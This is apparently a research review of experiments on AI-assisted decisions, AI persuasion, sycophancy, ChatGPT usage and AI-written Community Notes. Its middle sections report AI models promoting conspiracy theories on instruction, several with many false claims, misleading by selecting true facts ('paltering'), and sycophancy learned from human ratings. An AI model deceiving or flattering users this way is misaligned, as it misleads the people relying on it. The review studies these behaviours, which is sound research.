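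*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest numerical evidence of people ignoring good AI advice. Its 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, worked on difficult kidney cases and could list up to three diagnoses for each. Their lists included the correct diagnosis in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

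The doctors in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could change their answers. In 178 cases, they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. They under-relied on GPT-5 and corrected fewer than half of these answers (85). Over-reliance was rare. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion, but GPT-5 was usually right, so the doctors had relatively few chances to be misled.

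Before they saw any advice, the doctors in the AI group were right in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the control group. Perhaps they tried less hard because they knew help was coming, or happened to be less skilled. If they tried less hard, the fair measure of the benefit is the 20-point gap between the groups, not the 32-point improvement within the AI group.

The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between person and AI the help closed. For example, a rise from 37.2% to 57.5% closes about half of the gap to 77.1%.

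| Trial | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, ChatGPT available | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87–90% | 47–58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% | 67–83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

Everett and colleagues put the AI's solo score at 90% in their summary and 87% in their results. They found no significant difference between the AI alone and either group of AI-assisted doctors, but the AI's score came from only 30 answers, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

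The rows differ in cases, models and scoring, so they don't prove that a structured way of working closes more of the gap. The control groups differed too. Doctors without AI in the kidney trial didn't have the reference works that Goh and colleagues allowed, which probably made AI look more useful in that trial. All three trials also gave the AI an advantage, because someone had already gathered the relevant facts and written them up. In a clinic, the doctor has to find out that a patient stopped taking a pill, and the scores for the AI alone don't include that work.

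### Forecasts with a deliberately bad assistant

The medical trials used one AI model each. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared two assistants built on the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, so it is a rare test of premise 3 on a tool's users. One assistant had instructions based on the habits of superforecasters, such as starting from base rates, while the other was told to be overconfident and ignore base rates.

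In November 2023, 991 people recruited online made six forecasts for the end of December, such as the rouble's exchange rate and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea. The control group had an older, weaker chatbot that was told not to give forecasts. The table shows the average error, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
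|---|---|---|
| Weak chatbot, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Good assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately bad assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, both assistants clearly helped, with no significant difference between them. This would count against premise 3, at least for forecasts by ordinary people. But one question, about the Bitcoin network's computing speed, strongly affected the result. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many people confused the speed with the price of a bitcoin and gave answers that were far too low. The bad assistant's users did better partly because they gave much higher numbers. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%, a significant difference. There is a sensible reason to remove the question, but the researchers did so only after seeing the data, so another experiment is needed to confirm this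 support for premise 3.

The bad assistant's success is surprising because its forecasts were very inaccurate. When asked directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good assistant. People using the bad assistant did about as well on that question as the control group, so many of them must have ignored or corrected its number. They did worse than the control group on the rouble, where the assistant's forecast was 70% too high, perhaps because that error was less absurd and so harder to notice.

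The experiment doesn't show why the assistants helped, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes. Discussing a question with a capable chatbot may make people think harder, or any rough number may be useful to someone who has no idea how many migrants cross the Mediterranean in a month. The comparison group used a weak chatbot that refused to forecast, so the benefit over using no AI at all may be different.

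### Executives and Nvidia's share price

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes another experiment, which compared AI with colleagues. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of the chip company Nvidia's recent share price and forecast the price a month later. Some, again chosen at random, then consulted ChatGPT, while the others talked in small groups. Everyone then made a second forecast.

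The executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, these revisions turned out to have made the ChatGPT group's forecasts less accurate and the discussion groups' forecasts more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give prices to a fraction of a dollar, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

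The accuracy result is much weaker evidence than a sample of 300 would usually provide, because everyone forecast Nvidia's stock price on the same day. If Nvidia had announced unexpectedly good sales, the more optimistic group might have been more accurate. The version of ChatGPT that participants used also lacked current market data. The change in the forecasts is better evidence, since random assignment makes it likely that the two kinds of consultation caused it.

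There is separate evidence that language models make this kind of mistake. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that models expect recent trends in share prices to continue, although individual stocks' returns tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were too optimistic and their ranges too narrow. If a thousand investors ask the same model, they may all err in the same direction, and averaging their forecasts won't remove the error. A group of colleagues is more likely to include someone who thinks the price has risen too far.

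### Business advice in Kenya

Experiments that use share prices or written cases give people one well-defined task, whereas business owners must also decide which problem to work on. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, including fast-food stalls and poultry farms. Half could ask a GPT-4 assistant anything they liked over WhatsApp. The control group received business guides, which people in such studies rarely use. The researchers then tracked revenue and profit over two months.

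On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But in a comparison the researchers had planned in advance, performance rose by about 15% among owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median and fell by about 8% among those whose businesses had been doing worse. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% for the weaker group. The gain is less certain than the loss because its confidence interval just includes zero.

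Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, about two dozen suggestions per owner, but they followed different suggestions. Weaker owners were especially likely to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which can lose money if the business doesn't need either. Stronger owners chose ideas that suited their circumstances, such as a new detergent for a car wash or another source of power during blackouts.

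This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation of the bird experiment, that people who are good at a task are better at judging advice about it. The kidney trial found no clear difference by experience, and the forecasting experiment found none by skill, but the kidney trial was too small to detect such differences reliably. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), a pilot with 78 people working in teams, found a pattern similar to the Kenya study's. People's own abilities predicted their accuracy with AI, but the test scores of the models they used did not.

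The Kenyan result suggests that an AI tool that produces many good ideas may still harm people who can't tell which ones apply to them. A more useful assistant might ask what a shop earns on each sale before suggesting a price cut.

### Helping people judge the advice

The doctors in the kidney trial mostly erred by ignoring good advice, and the weaker Kenyan owners by following bad advice. A remedy has to help people tell good advice from bad. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved accuracy and incorrect advice pushed it below the level people reached alone. In a 2023 experiment by the consulting firm BCG, participants performed 40% better with GPT-4 on a creative product task and 23% worse with it on a business problem beyond the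 model's abilities.

People can also over-rely on AI by failing to act when it doesn't prompt them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes these omission errors from commission errors, where someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. If an AI tool doesn't mention a drug interaction, a doctor may not look for one. Experiments that count only how often people follow bad suggestions miss omission errors.

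In the 2024 review, neither showing the AI's confidence nor adding an explanation made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Showing confidence is meant to help people decide when to rely on the AI. If the confidence is well calibrated, a doctor can accept a diagnosis the AI rates as 95% likely and investigate one it rates as 55% likely. But the doctor also needs to know how reliable their own judgement is on that case.

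The 2026 review found more augmentation where the AI explained its answers, though the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. A good explanation could let a doctor check an answer against the patient's blood test, but a fluent, wrong one could make a mistake more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, which reports a radiology experiment, attributes differences in doctors' accuracy to the format of the explanation. Whether explanations help may therefore depend on what kind the AI gives.

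Training people to use AI is promising, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country. After a course on using AI, doctors scored 71.4% with AI and 42.6% without it, a much larger gain than in Goh and colleagues' trial. But this gain measures the effect of having AI. To measure the effect of the course, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained doctors using the same AI.

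People may also learn when to trust an AI by finding out whether its advice was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most gave participants no such feedback. It found tentative evidence of more synergy in those that did. Feedback could work well for a shop that orders bread every day, but poorly for decisions whose results come late or never.

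Another approach is to divide the work between the person and the AI, rather than have the person choose between two complete answers. For example, an AI system could check a thousand invoices for duplicates while an accountant handles those with unusual terms. Only three experiments in the 2024 review divided the work in advance, too few to show whether it helped. In the 2026 review, pairs that divided the work showed more augmentation and more synergy, but the way of working was not randomly assigned across those studies.

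Software can also combine answers from people and AI models without a person making the final choice. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes research by Abels and Lenaerts, who found that mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models. Individual models were more accurate than individual people, but the people's answers varied more. Combining answers helps only when the errors differ, so it helps less if people consult the AI before answering and copy its mistakes.

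### From experiments to competition

For tasks like those in the experiments, the average gains in both reviews support premise 2, that unassisted decisions will stop being competitive. On difficult kidney cases, for example, doctors with AI would usually outscore doctors without it.

But the argument from rivalry relied heavily on AI making decisions faster, and the medical trials show no clear time savings. Doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues took an estimated 82 seconds less per case with ChatGPT, but the confidence interval runs from 195 seconds less to 31 seconds more. The kidney trial found no difference in time. Reading and judging an AI's advice may take up most of the time it saves.

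The Kenyan experiment counts against a general version of the premise, because owners without the assistant did no worse on average, and weaker owners who had it would have done better without it. It also comes closest of these experiments to real competition, since it measured business results. But the researchers gave the assistant to a few hundred businesses scattered across a country. If every car wash in one town had received the tip about the detergent, none would have gained much of an advantage, and if they had all been advised to cut prices, they might all have lost money.

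More accurate forecasts don't always increase sales either. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study in which AI help made bakeries' forecasts of next-day sales more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. This could happen if a bakery bakes less and runs out before closing time. A rival that wastes more bread might then gain its late customers.

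Experiments that last an hour also can't show what happens over years. A doctor may learn which kinds of AI advice to distrust, or may lose the skill needed to notice a mistake. Even the Kenyan study tracked businesses for only two months after their owners got the assistant, too short a time to tell whether the weaker owners would have learned from their losses.

Newer models could change the results in a more predictable way, because they will outdo people at more tasks. On tasks like these, pairs in the 2024 review did worse than the AI alone. If a future system identified 95% of the birds correctly by itself, the same people might use it to score above the 90% they reached with the old one but still below 95%, which would give competitors a reason to let the AI decide alone.

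How far this applies may depend on the decision. The same 2026 paper describes a large field experiment on forecasting retail demand. AI alone did best on short-term forecasts in very uncertain conditions, while people improved the AI's accuracy on longer-term forecasts in more stable conditions.

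## Controlled experiments: whether AI conversations make beliefs more accurate

Most of the AI assistants in those experiments had instructions to help the user. A chatbot can also be told to argue for one side, and the people it persuades may end up closer to the truth or further from it. Finnveden's measure of asymmetric persuasion, from his 2024 analysis for Forethought, compares how well AI can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything. If AI is equally good at both, it gives more influence to whoever writes its instructions, whether or not they are honest.

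An experiment in which a chatbot argues only for true claims can't show whether true claims are more persuasive than false ones. Researchers also have to test whether people resist when the chatbot argues for false claims.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. Participants rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo that took about eight minutes. For a randomly chosen group, the model had instructions to argue against the theory and answer the evidence each person had given. The control group talked to it about something unrelated.

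In the results as first published, belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in one experiment, and 12.3 points more in a second. In both, the treatment group's belief fell by about 20% from its initial level. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again 10 days and two months later, and found no sign that the effect had faded. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who considered the theory most important to their worldview.

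*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper after the researchers found inconsistencies in their data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. A news release by Meagan Phelan of the journal's publisher said that the researchers had applied the screening rules differently in the paper and the analysis, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 the researchers released a corrected version, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 conspiracy believers instead of 2,190, and the researchers still report a 20% reduction in conspiracy beliefs that lasted two months.

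The model mostly persuaded people with accurate information. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true and none false. Later experiments count against another possible explanation, that people listened because they saw AI as a neutral party. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked even when people thought the AI was a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI.

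Old conspiracy theories are easy for a model to rebut because it can draw on decades of published rebuttals. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot on theories about events that had only just happened. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, they studied 1,514 Americans with conspiratorial beliefs about the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. The chatbot reduced these beliefs too, although it had to acknowledge when there was too little information to draw a conclusion.

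### Talking people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to a model that argued for or against it. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100. The researchers allowed the models to lie in every row except the third.

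| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the difference between the two directions could be due to chance. GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, with or without OpenAI's ordinary safeguards.

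Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut its misleading effect by almost two thirds and barely changed its corrective effect. The misleading effect fell partly because GPT-4o no longer promoted the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. When it did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's.

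These figures give a rough idea of how much the instruction could matter. Suppose a share p of conversations argue against false theories and the rest argue for them. With the standard model, average belief stays the same when 12.9p = 11.9(1 − p), which makes p about 48%. With the instruction, it stays the same when 11.0p = 4.6(1 − p), which makes p about 29%. Average belief in false theories would then fall even if two thirds of the conversations promoted them. But a propagandist would leave the instruction out, so the protection would have to come from the developer.

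One developer had already built in something like it. GPT-5.2, which isn't in the table, argued for the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations where the researchers told it to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points. In those conversations, 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro.

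Checking individual claims would not catch every misleading argument. In the quarter of conversations where standard GPT-4o's claims were most accurate overall, it still raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 11.5 points. It can do this by choosing true facts that suggest a false conclusion, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering". For instance, a chatbot arguing that the moon landings were fake could point out that the US government lied about other things during the Cold War.

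Truth had an advantage in some respects. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the first experiment, misled participants learned in a second conversation which claims were false, and their belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. This correction came straight away, so nobody knows whether the false beliefs would have lasted two months, as the effect of the 2024 conversations did.

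The advantage was clearest in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points when the models argued against it. The proportion rose by at most 9 points with any model when the models argued for the theory, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about claims that could damage their reputation.

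### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Political opinions are harder to judge than conspiracy theories, because often no fact settles whether, say, a tax should go up. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how far conversations moved opinions and separately checked the accuracy of the models' claims. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 issues. Software rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

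Using ten times as much computing power to train a model made it about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point. Prompting mattered more. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

The researchers also trained a second model on past conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked one. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. It also made one small model at least as persuasive as a version of the far larger GPT-4o, so propagandists wouldn't need the most advanced AI.

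The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Instructing a newer version of GPT-4o to provide facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower. Having a second model choose the replies lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that persuasive chatbots make many more claims and get more of them wrong. The researchers estimate that a chatbot using the most persuasive combination of methods would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made 5.6, with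 16% inaccurate. That is roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 5 and 1 for the average chatbot.

If falsehoods add little persuasive power, a developer could require a chatbot to be accurate without making it much less convincing. The conspiracy experiments support this, since telling GPT-4o to be accurate hardly weakened its arguments against false theories.

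### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with an AI system or a human, without being told which. On political issues, ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than the ordinary people, 5.9 more than the canvassers and 4.6 more than the debaters.

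The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues and had done about eight hours of paid research. They could also win £1,000. Many then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. They still lost to the AI by 4.1 points. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it match the debaters by writing replies of about 50 words and waiting about a minute and a half before sending each one. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

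In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence. This result extends premise 2, that unassisted decisions will stop being competitive, to persuasion. A campaign that relies on people to send its messages could lose to one that uses AI, even if it has the better case.

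People were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. Across the groups, the number of claims a persuader made predicted changes in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Nobody can check 37 claims in a 15-minute conversation, so people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on those who build and deploy the AI than on its audience.

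The AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the 2025 experiments, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The change in conspiracy beliefs seems to have lasted better, perhaps because someone who learns why the evidence for a theory is wrong has less reason to return to it, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about tax or immigration.

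### Sycophancy

The persuasive chatbots had instructions to change people's minds. A sycophantic chatbot can do harm by failing to correct people's mistakes, and developers can create one unintentionally. Developers commonly refine chatbots by having people compare two answers to the same question. A second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with high predicted ratings.

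Suppose a student asks whether her essay is ready to hand in, and it isn't. One answer praises the essay, and the other points out that its second half contradicts the first. If 55% of raters prefer the praise, a model trained on their ratings will tend to score the praise higher. Training a chatbot hard enough to raise that score can make it praise nearly every essay, even though almost half the raters preferred the criticism.

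Experiments suggest that users reward sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic answers could harm people's judgement, yet people who received them rated themselves 13% more likely to use the same AI again for similar questions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave a chatbot with an objective manner 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47.

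The same problem appeared in the conspiracy experiments. People rated the chatbot that promoted their theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and said it had better arguments and more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to it. Training a chatbot on these ratings would reward the version that misled people.

Evidence on whether sycophancy makes users more confident is mixed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites 2025 findings by Rathje and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues that it does. But in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, confidence rose by an average of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between objective, ordinary and sycophantic chatbots. The discussions lasted only three or four exchanges, which may have been too few for a difference to appear. Or talking a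 question over may make people more confident whatever the chatbot says.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* uses a task in which people have to discover a hidden rule. Such a task helps explain how flattery could mislead people without any false statements. Suppose the rule is that three numbers must increase, and someone guesses that they must be even numbers that go up by two. A chatbot that only agrees with people could offer 4, 6, 8 and then 10, 12, 14. Both examples fit the guess as well as the rule, so they can't show whether the guess is right, but the person may feel more certain after each one. If the chatbot offered 1, 2, 7 instead, the person would immediately see the mistake, because those numbers follow the rule but don't fit the guess.

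### Whether people know more afterwards

Finnveden proposed testing whether an AI system misleads its users by checking whether they answer questions on a topic better or worse after talking to it about related matters. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports similar trials with 2,858 people. Participants researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and the researchers measured their belief in true and false statements before and after.

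Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount with both tools. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body where many of the researchers work, adds that this held for all four issues in the trials, even when the chatbot had instructions to be more persuasive. So a chatbot that makes more false claims when arguing for a position can still leave people better informed when they use it for research.

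Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found a similar result for US crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantially more than those who used Google. So on simple factual questions, someone who refuses AI but searches the web may lose very little.

In an experiment, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters access to BallotBot, a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the state's November 2024 referendums, and gave others an ordinary digital voter guide. BallotBot's users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. This suggests that a chatbot can improve knowledge without making people overconfident, at least when its designers give it a reliable source. But few political questions have an official guide, and the experiment didn't compare BallotBot with a general-purpose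 chatbot.

### Whether truth wins by default

These experiments support premise 3, that tools differ in how much they help people reach the truth. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-4o, which raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points with one set of instructions and by 4.6 with another. The comparison isn't perfect, since the researchers recruited the two groups separately, but the difference is large. GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build a much stronger preference for truth into a product.

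Without such a choice by the designer, true claims have at best a partial advantage over false ones. Arguing for true claims produced more of the very large changes of mind and had much more influence on what people would post, but on average the models were about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. Finnveden cited an earlier test in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things. The newer results give little reason to expect that advantage in every model.

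People in the experiments hardly noticed inaccurate claims and often preferred the chatbot that misled or flattered them, so user reviews would be a poor guide to accuracy and could hide what Forethought calls epistemic misalignment. Outside testers can do better where they have facts to check against, but they also need to look for true claims that together suggest a false conclusion.

People in these studies talked to a chatbot only once or a few times, and repeated use could make the effects larger or smaller. If an effect shrinks to 40% of its size each month, and a monthly conversation adds as much as the first one did, the total levels off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. The total would be lower if people tired of hearing the same arguments, and higher if they came to trust the chatbot. The studies also don't show what happens when people hear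 from several chatbots that disagree.

The participants were also volunteers, mostly paid, who talked to whichever chatbot the researchers gave them. Outside an experiment, people who believe a conspiracy theory choose whether to discuss it with a chatbot and which one to use, and they can stop when it disagrees. An accurate chatbot might then correct very few false beliefs, because the people who hold them would be using a different one.

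## Deployed tools: usage records, field studies and surveys

People already ask AI a huge number of questions outside experiments. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. To protect privacy, software removed personal details before a language model sorted one message from each conversation by what the user wanted. "Asking" messages seek information or advice that could help the user understand something or make a better decision. "Doing" messages request a finished product, such as an email, and "expressing" messages request neither.

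Requests for information or advice made up 49% of messages over the whole period and 51.6% by late June 2025. People on ChatGPT's consumer plans were then sending about 2.6 billion messages a day, and roughly 1.4 billion of those were such requests.

Many of these messages had little to do with a decision, since the category also includes questions like who was president after Lincoln. A second classification, using a list of work activities developed with the US Department of Labor, put only 8.5% of all messages under making decisions and solving problems. That category is probably too narrow. A parent who asks what a rash looks like is only getting information, but may use it to decide whether to see a doctor.

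### Use without competition

These records support the first half of premise 2, that people will use AI to make decisions. They can't test the second half, that people who refuse will lose out, because they include neither people who don't use ChatGPT nor the results of anyone's decisions. Chatterji and colleagues argue that ChatGPT probably makes workers more productive by supporting their decisions, but they didn't measure productivity. They found that users' replies suggested satisfaction over four times as often as dissatisfaction, but people can also be satisfied with an answer that flatters them.

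Between June 2024 and June 2025, work-related ChatGPT messages grew 3.4-fold, while non-work messages grew eightfold and reached 73% of the total. Competition probably explains little of the growth outside work. The data exclude ChatGPT's business plans, so they may understate growth at work.

To find out whether non-users lose out, researchers would have to follow people or organisations that have a tool and similar ones that don't, and compare them. Studies of two deployed tools provide part of this evidence. One is Community Notes on X, where AI systems and volunteers write corrections to the same posts, and the other is an AI assistant in Kenyan clinics.

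### How Community Notes chooses what to show

On X, volunteers propose notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. To apply this rule, software estimates each rater's viewpoint as a number, based on their past ratings. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that this number closely follows political leaning, with negative values for the left and positive values for the right.

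In simplified form, the software looks for the numbers that best fit

rating = note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0.

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | Overall approval | Slant | Helpfulness |
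|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0 | 0.75 |

Note A would win a simple vote, but the software attributes much of Note A's support to slant, so Note B gets the higher helpfulness score. The software also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear.

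The rule tests for agreement rather than truth, so it could fail if both sides share a mistake. The results for notes written by people are encouraging. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues in which 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate, and an estimate by Slaughter and colleagues that reposts of a misleading post fall by 46% once a note appears on it. Notes help less when they arrive late, and volunteers don't always have time to write them.

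### How AI writers joined

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and AI systems write notes while only people rate them. X accepted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Anyone can now build an AI writer, but it has to pass a test before volunteers see its notes. Of its 50 most recent notes, at least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass a check for abuse, and enough must score well on another model's prediction of whether readers would find them helpful.

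After that, the number of notes a writer may publish depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can publish 500. Human writers average about 1.4%, because raters find 10.4% of their notes helpful and 9.0% unhelpful. Most of the rest never get a clear rating.

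The Community Writer, built by SpaceXAI, the company that runs Community Notes, is by far the busiest AI writer. It drafts several notes with each of two versions of the Grok model, picks the best draft from each, and runs them through further models that check for weak sources or repeated mistakes. To flag a photo as misleadingly used, for example, a note must cite a source that shows exactly the same photo in its original context. Another program monitors the ratings of published notes and withdraws those that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

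Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that in June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters accepted. Its notes received only 22% of volunteers' ratings, partly because it withdraws failing notes early. Still, raters accepted a note on only 7.9% to 10.5% of the posts it wrote about, depending on how the posts reached it.

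### What the AI writers added

Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of notes accepted each day rose by 86%. Miller and colleagues attribute part of the rise to AI writers, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much was due to them, because the number of misleading posts or of volunteers rating notes may also have increased.

In June 2026, 42% of posts with an accepted note had no note from a human writer. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw a good AI note and felt no need to write another. If so, people would have written notes on some of these posts without the AI notes, and the 42% overstates how many extra posts AI covered. On another 30% of posts with an accepted note, no AI system had proposed one, so X would lose many corrections if people stopped writing notes. Miller and colleagues found that human notes often did well on fast-changing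 topics and topics that require a feel for context.

Speed depends on the platform's rules as well as on the AI. AI writers can only write notes on posts that X sends them, and X chooses these partly by how many users have asked for a note. In its most selective feed, the median post was about ten hours old when it arrived. In the broadest feed, which also includes posts where someone has asked Grok if the claim is true, the median was about three hours, and a tenth of posts arrived within nine minutes. By using all the feeds, the Community Writer published the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where it and someone else both wrote one.

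An earlier AI writer was usually slower than people. Li and Bakker ran it from November 2025 to January 2026, when AI writers had to wait until enough users flagged a post. On posts that received both kinds of note, people had written 66% of their notes before the AI wrote its own. Raters accepted 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human notes on the same set of posts. The delay makes these rates hard to compare, since the typical AI note had 22 ratings and the typical human note had 51.

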